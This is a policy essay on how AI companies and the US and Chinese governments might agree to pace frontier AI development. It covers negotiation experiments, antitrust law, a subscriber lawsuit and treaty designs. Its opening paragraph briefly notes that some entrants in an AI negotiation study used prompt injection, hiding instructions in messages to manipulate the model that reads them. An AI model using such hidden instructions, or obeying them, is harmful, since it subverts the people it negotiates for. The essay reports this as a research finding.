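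In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people from around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents reached deals more often, but dominant agents took more of the value when they did reach a deal. People face the same trade-off, and an AI negotiator that pushed for the largest share could be harmful if failing to reach a deal meant a race to develop powerful AI. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the model that reads it. A government that told its AI negotiator the worst terms it would accept would risk having a rival extract them.

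Games with non-binding promises are a closer match for talks between states. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes Meta's Cicero, a 2022 system that combined a language model with a planning program to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can then break them. In an online league, Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game. Its success shows that software can cooperate and compete through conversation, but not that it can build an agreement that everyone keeps.

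Most experiments with AI negotiators remove the problem of compliance. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), nine open models with at most 70 billion parameters bargained in a small market alongside simpler programs. Each model played each role for 40 simulated days. The software enforced the rules on which offers were allowed and limited how offers could change from one turn to the next, but rival states have no such software between them. The models were also far smaller than the best ones available in November 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what a frontier system could do.

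AI might be more useful as a mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several joint statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to choose one. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

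Those participants had little to gain by hiding what they thought. Rival developers would have more to gain, so even a skilled mediator would need something like the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose. The parties would also have to trust whoever built and ran the mediator. China would have good reason to refuse one from an American frontier developer, particularly if that developer's pace was under negotiation.

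## Agreements between companies, and competition law

American developers, unlike rival states, can make contracts with each other that a court can enforce. But the same courts enforce competition law (called antitrust law in the US), which forbids most agreements between rivals to produce less. An agreement to pace AI development looks very much like one of those. In September 2026 the leaders of four AI companies spoke publicly in favour of slowing down, and six days later some of their customers sued.

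### What the companies have said and signed

Anthropic went first. On 4 June it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, a passage that Felstead (2026) examines in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. By the first evening about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.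 Elon Musk's company, SpaceXAI, was absent.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But signing it did not commit anyone to act. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text understated the danger, while Mowshowitz thought that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Though weak, the statement could still help in a stag hunt, because each company now knew that senior people at its rivals also wanted a way to slow down.

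Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. It set out three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support, because some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Pacing in this plan means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

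Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has costs, though he didn't say how much slower.

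On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

| Layer | Task |
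|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release |
| **Internal checking team** | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| **External auditor or evaluator** | Judge independently whether the controls work |
| **Independent board committee** | Receive reports from the other three and make sure problems get fixed |

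The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These layers govern how carefully a company monitors its models, and it could adopt all four without slowing its AI development.

The accord creates no new regulatory duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It may have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices both competition and consumer protection, could treat it as deceptive if a company falsely told customers that it had these controls.

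In November Amodei turned from agreements to legislation. His second essay proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. These would be binding only if Congress passed the law. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. Embedded evaluators had already started work there, and at the end of the month the company also paused general releases of its new advanced models.

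None of these public documents contains a promise from one developer to another to slow down. This matters because American law treats a company's own decision to slow down very differently from an agreement with its rivals to do so.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. It applies only when two or more parties act together, so a developer that pauses by itself doesn't break it, whatever its reasons.

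An agreement needn't be a signed contract. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each had taken part knowing that the plan needed the others' cooperation.

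But similar behaviour alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, since rivals often act alike for their own reasons. The law firm Steptoe draws a similar lesson from *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. Hotels had used the same pricing software, but they hadn't pooled confidential information or agreed to follow its recommendations, and the case failed.

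This leaves room for some of the cooperation that game theory predicts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces for as long as it sees the other pacing. Neither needs to promise anything, so the firms resemble two petrol stations that watch each other's prices, which American law allows. But the firms need to talk to settle on a pace, and each may want private evidence that the other is keeping to it. Those conversations could turn lawful parallel behaviour into an agreement. An assurance contract, which takes effect once enough rivals sign, is an explicit agreement.

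Making an offer in public doesn't remove the risk either. The FTC regards an invitation to collude as unlawful even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. The company's chief executive had used a conference call with analysts to outline terms for ending a price war with its only rival.

### Two ways to judge a pact

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without asking what good they might do. Lawyers call these illegal *per se*. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which requires the plaintiff to show first that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

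Agreements to limit output usually fall into the first group. Felstead warns that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The Supreme Court made an exception in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. It applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but the NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it harder to use this argument, since each can make its product without agreeing on a pace.

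The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on a type of model when one of them finds a dangerous capability.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company decides for itself under public pressure** | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
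| **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause** | Moderate, because one company's failed test stops the others' work | The companies have to give the auditor real power |
| **The companies agree with each other to pause** | High, and possibly illegal *per se* | A court may refuse to enforce the agreement |
| **A law requires the pause** | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

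Verification, notification and penalties all make a pact more reliable, but they also provide the clearest proof that it exists. If the pact is illegal, the companies lose their apparent advantage over states, which was that a court would enforce the pact by fining a company such as Alder for racing. The court could instead fine Alder for agreeing to pace its development.

That fine could be large, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, pacing together is worth 10 more to each than racing. If each company's customers could prove that they lost 10 from slower progress, each company would owe 30, and the pact would be worth joining only if the chance of losing in court was below one in three. In the stag hunt, pacing together is worth 40 more to each, so damages of 30 wouldn't deter either company,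 though a judge could still order them to stop.

### Why a safety motive is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price before a customer chose one of them, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry couldn't defend an agreement by saying that competition in its own market was harmful.

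That is uncomfortably close to the argument for pacing, which says that competition between developers makes AI dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a cautious company that relied on this view would risk years of litigation.

The Court did accept in its 1978 decision that some professional rules can promote competition. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that some later opinions have judged professional standards under the rule of reason when similar conduct elsewhere would have been illegal *per se*. A common safety test could qualify as such a rule, because customers can't easily judge a model's safety themselves and a reliable test would help them choose. A speed limit is harder to defend this way, because it gives customers no new information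 and takes away the choice of a faster-improving product.

### What could make cooperation safer

| Route | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards body** | Make it likely that a court weighs benefits against harms | A cap on speed would still limit output |
| **Informal government request** | Help explain why the companies met | Nearly all the legal risk |
| **Business review letter** | Tell the companies whether the Justice Department intends to sue over a particular plan | States and customers could still sue |
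| **New agency guidelines** | Describe which kinds of cooperation the agencies accept | Courts could disagree |
| **Exemption passed by Congress** | Protect whatever the law covers | Foreign competition law would still apply |
| **Legal duty to pause** | Remove nearly all the risk, since the companies would be obeying a law | Congress would have to set the thresholds |

A standards body has to treat competitors fairly. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel producers packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people they had recruited to vote against plastic electrical conduit, which competed with their steel conduit. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A body run by three or four leading AI companies would invite suspicion that it, too, was using its standards to exclude competitors.

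Congress has given joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must use the rule of reason, and companies that register a project can avoid triple damages. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Two developers could probably use it to test each other's models, but they couldn't use it to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that courts should ordinarily apply the rule of reason to work on standards and safety testing, and that some of this work should have explicit protection.

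An invitation from the White House wouldn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval from officials would not have given them immunity. By the same reasoning, the accord's call for regular meetings wouldn't protect companies that used a meeting to agree on a common pace.

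The Defense Production Act allows the US government to formally approve voluntary agreements between companies, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to let competitors coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the act mainly to increase supply, so it would be an awkward basis for an agreement to slow production.

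The Justice Department and the FTC could act sooner. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were writing new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Congress could go further and amend the research act to permit limits on output, provided they were temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. Congress passed a similar exemption in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

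### The rules in Europe

European Union competition law covers both agreements and looser "concerted practices". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had cooperated legitimately on the cleaner technology, then used that cooperation to hold it back. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

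The treaty also allows restrictive agreements that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave some competition. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission let manufacturers jointly stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings for buyers. That is a more promising precedent for AI safety than anything in *Professional Engineers*. The cases differ, though, because AI developers would be delaying new products rather than withdrawing old ones. An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe.

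### The customers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, giving subscribers less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

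Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The confirmation it cites is a 15 September statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating for some weeks. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination.

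Amodei wrote in his essay that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver. In the case against him, the plaintiffs argue that this shows the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead regardless.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes the plaintiffs' objection to a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. The plaintiffs don't object to a company that slows down by itself, or to companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption. This concession fits the law, which generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition. Most of Amodei's November essay would therefore be hard to attack, since the essay asks for legislation.

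The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is what the companies allegedly agreed to. The published replies to Amodei supported the general idea, and his essay presented limits on speed as a future step that needed government help. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests private contact, but the companies may have been discussing tests or security. *Interstate Circuit* shows that a court can infer an agreement from an open invitation, but in that case the distributors also complied with the letter.

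The plaintiffs would also have to show that progress slowed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The plaintiffs could reply that progress would have been even faster without the alleged agreement, but that is hard to measure.

The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the suit the day after it was filed. The first months of such a case are usually spent on the defendants' request to dismiss it, when the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they could amount to an agreement. Even a case dismissed at that stage could make company lawyers more nervous about the next joint statement.

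### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A full waiver would take an act of Congress, because the Justice Department and the FTC can decide not to sue but can't take away a customer's right to do so.

Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public confidence in its safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Companies can probably share tests, report incidents and hire evaluators under existing law, which may slow their development. They take a much bigger legal risk if they agree on how fast to develop AI,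 which is part of Amodei's second step.

Fear of competition law may still be holding back legitimate work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but concentrated on models they had already released. Felstead suggests the companies may have been worried about antitrust scrutiny. They also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models away from a competitor, so their choice is only weak evidence that the law deterred them.

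Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and several wanted guidance instead. One recommended that business review letters be issued promptly, and warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw it more easily, and feared that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon be weighing every fashionable social goal. A third favored regulation in advance, arguing that developers had shown that their own incentives wouldn't keep people safe.

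Subscribers and state attorneys general do not have to follow the federal agencies' guidance on what is lawful, as *Buist* illustrates. Guidance would reassure companies about joint testing, where the legal risk is already fairly low, but would reassure them less about an agreement on the pace of development.

An exemption also has little political support. Senators had tried to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said in September that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned whether companies could sincerely ask for regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible if the shield is meant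 to last only until regulation arrives, but a permanent shield would be much harder to justify.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption by October. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", accusing the leading companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast everyone's technology should advance.

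Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race when he proposed it. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf would rather see the government enforce the law aggressively than let the industry design its own supervision.

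Amodei partly answers these criticisms in his second essay, where he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and proposes a law instead of a private arrangement. The claim about Anthropic's sacrifices is the company's own account. The proposed law is a better reply to Gomez, because legislators would write the rules in public and other companies could argue against them, but it does less to answer Karpf, who objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation at all.

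Whether a slowdown protects the leaders' advantage depends on its terms. Suppose Alder's capability is 100 and Cedar's is 70, and the agreement lets the frontier rise by 5 a year. If the limit applies only at the frontier and Cedar can improve by 15 a year, Cedar catches up in three years. If every company may improve by only 5 a year, Cedar stays 30 behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

Audits and evaluations can also give large companies an advantage, because small developers have less revenue to pay for them. A law could exempt developers well below the frontier, or fund their evaluations. The savings from a joint slowdown would be a harder problem. If all the leading developers agreed to train fewer models, each could spend less on compute without losing customers to the others, so even companies that cared nothing about safety might want to sign. Requiring them to spend the savings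 on safety research would make the agreement less attractive to a cartel.

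## Agreements between states

A law that slowed every American developer would leave Alibaba and its Chinese rivals free to continue. To limit developers in both countries, the United States and China would need a treaty or a looser arrangement. Researchers have drafted several treaties. In the autumn of 2026, the two governments agreed on much smaller steps.

### Three designs for a treaty

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor those that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used about 20 times the 10²⁴ limit to train GPT-4, which came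 out in 2023.

Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and let inspectors monitor it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40 per cent of that in practice, the largest cluster exempt from registration would need about five years to reach the training limit. A cheat could link many small clusters, but would have to buy hundreds of chips unnoticed.

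A fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve, so the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient or bring superintelligence closer. This is the hardest clause to enforce, because such research may need only a few people and a few chips. Governments would have to police what scientists study and stop people from using existing AI models to do the banned research.

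The *conditional AI safety treaty* would let development continue until it looked too dangerous. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed it in 2024 and developed it the next year with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, its security and how it is run. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

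*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggested an international organisation that would certify states instead of companies. A state would pass if its own regulators held developers to shared standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states.

| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty | Certification |
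|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Development that the institutes judge too risky | Civilian AI that falls short of shared standards |
| **Who must join** | The United States and China, then everyone else | States whose institutes form the network | Enough large markets to make exclusion expensive |
| **How members check** | They track chips, monitor their use and investigate research | They audit models, security and management | They audit each state's regulation |
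| **What follows a breach** | Penalties from sanctions up to force as a last resort | An order to pause | Loss of trade |
| **What members gain** | An end to the race, and continued use of today's AI | Freedom to develop until the risk is too high | Access to markets and chips |

MIRI's draft would require the most and impose the heaviest penalties. Scher and colleagues thought it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but accepted that progress in AI could weaken it and that governments lacked the will. Certification would require much less, and it leaves out military projects, the ones rival states fear most. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, also includes an arrangement between the United States and China.

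The conditional treaty should be the easiest to sign, because a government that doubts the danger can expect that the pause will never happen. But its members would have to agree on who can order a pause. Suppose each institute recognises a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly judges a safe one dangerous 10 per cent of the time, and the institutes' mistakes are independent.

| Who can order a pause | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped by mistake |
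|---|---|---|
| **Either of two institutes** | 96% | 19% |
| **Two institutes acting together** | 64% | 1% |
| **Any two of three institutes** | 90% | 3% |

These figures assume honest judges. An American or Chinese institute would be under pressure to clear its own country's models and condemn its rival's. If either institute could order a pause alone, each state could stop its rival's work, but if both had to agree, each state could protect its own work by having its institute refuse. With three institutes, the third would settle every dispute between the other two, so both states would care a great deal about who ran it.

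### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The US and Chinese governments then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version uses AI, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

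A near miss may have prompted the creation of the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that an American analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before negotiators met in New York. Neither government has linked the two events, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the story.

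The channel still lacks rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu, the two sides hadn't settled who decides when an incident meets that threshold, and China doesn't want the United States to set the definition alone.

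The United States and the Soviet Union made a more precise promise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Even a clear rule like this works only if officials take each other's calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

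Chinese commentators expected the November exchange to fill some of these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying there was too little time in September for specifics. It suggests agreeing first on what counts as a major risk, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had hoped for a common view of dangers such as runaway AI agents.

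Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange on testing. Neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor Bessent's account to reporters mentions an agreed definition, a testing method or a working channel. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

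The main result came from Bessent, who said the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's more general account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. The two versions are compatible, but a state that wanted to hold China to Bessent's version would have no Chinese text to quote. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

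In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, which makes it more ambitious but vaguer. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets after a few seconds counts as "involved", and an outside observer could not easily tell that officer from one who had checked every target.

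| Step | What the two sides accepted | What a limit on development would still need |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Something to limit |
| **Incident channel** | To set up a way of contacting each other | A limit, and a duty to report breaches of it |
| **Human involvement** | To keep people in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Rules about building AI as well as using it |

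None of these steps slows AI development, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow it. The steps could still make a crisis less dangerous. At the September summit the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working crisis channel might have helped with the cargo ship, if the Americans had been willing to ask China about it first.

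### Why the United States says it cannot pause

Bessent put the American position bluntly: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership.

The administration also objects to international rules in principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). So even if China were willing to pause, the American government would be wary of the treaty needed to confirm the pause.

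China's public position is more favorable to international rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Xi's call for human control is compatible with a slowdown but includes no offer of one. Supporting a UN process also commits China to little while the United States refuses to take part in anything binding.

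Bessent's argument is a good argument against the United States pausing alone, because in either game between Alder and Birch, a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. The argument is much weaker against a pause that takes effect only if China joins and that both sides can check. The United States would have to offer such a pause to know that China would refuse it. A Chinese official could also quote Bessent to show that the Americans won't pause, and in a stag hunt, statements like this can keep both sides racing.

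The risk of a pause depends partly on the size of the American lead, and the evidence on this is mixed. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making AI chips. Yet Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model was only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people compare answers. With that gap, people would prefer the American model's answer about 55 per cent of the time. A long lead in chips would give the United States some room to slow down, at least while China depended on chips it couldn't make. But the narrow gap between models suggests the United States has less room than Bessent's remark implies.

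Chips are also the obvious thing for the United States to offer, but its trade representative said they were not on the agenda in September. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to Bessent, the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few. More H200s would therefore be worth little to China as a side payment. Better chips would be worth more, but they would also help China catch up if the agreement collapsed.

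### What three older treaties traded, checked and punished

Proposals for an AI treaty usually borrow from agreements on weapons or the environment.

| Treaty | What members traded | How they check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | Most states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks | International inspectors account for nuclear material | A report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
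| **Montreal Protocol (1987)** | All members phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and rich members paid poorer ones to do it | Members report what they make and trade, and scientists measure the air | Help with complying, backed by the threat of trade restrictions |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | All members gave up the same weapons | No formal system | A complaint to the Security Council |

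The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for controlling AI chips. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium that is hard to make, and inspectors can measure how much a state has. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in about that time. An AI treaty would need a similar deadline, so that other states could respond before a secret training run finished.

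AI chips, like plutonium, are scarce. But unlike plutonium, a finished model can be copied by anyone who steals it, so an inspector who found the chips used to train a forbidden model would still have to find every copy.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is enforced unevenly, because the five states it allows to have nuclear weapons can also veto action by the UN Security Council. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The United States or China could veto any Council penalty for breaking an AI treaty, so members would need another way to punish a breach.

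The Montreal Protocol worked better, partly because it addressed an easier problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted, so the largest member had a reason to restrain itself whatever the others did. American companies such as DuPont also expected to sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

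Neither condition holds for AI. A country that stops development on its own gains little safety if another continues, and nobody can sell a safe substitute for superintelligence. An AI agreement could more easily copy the protocol's payments to poorer members and its restrictions on trade with outsiders. Both worked because members controlled something that others wanted, as the suppliers of advanced chips do now.

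Atmospheric measurements also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run in the same way, though they could look for the heat and power use of a large data centre.

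The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme in laboratories that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992. Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

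States could verify the limit on training in MIRI's draft by counting scarce AI chips, much as inspectors account for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft's other main clause, a ban on research, is more like the ban on biological weapons. In both AI and biology, the same laboratory can do useful and forbidden work, a few skilled people can make a large difference, and companies don't want inspectors to see their methods. Because research has no scarce material to count, states would have to rely mostly on witnesses and spies, who took years to establish what the Soviet biological weapons program was doing.

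### Whether treaties change what states do

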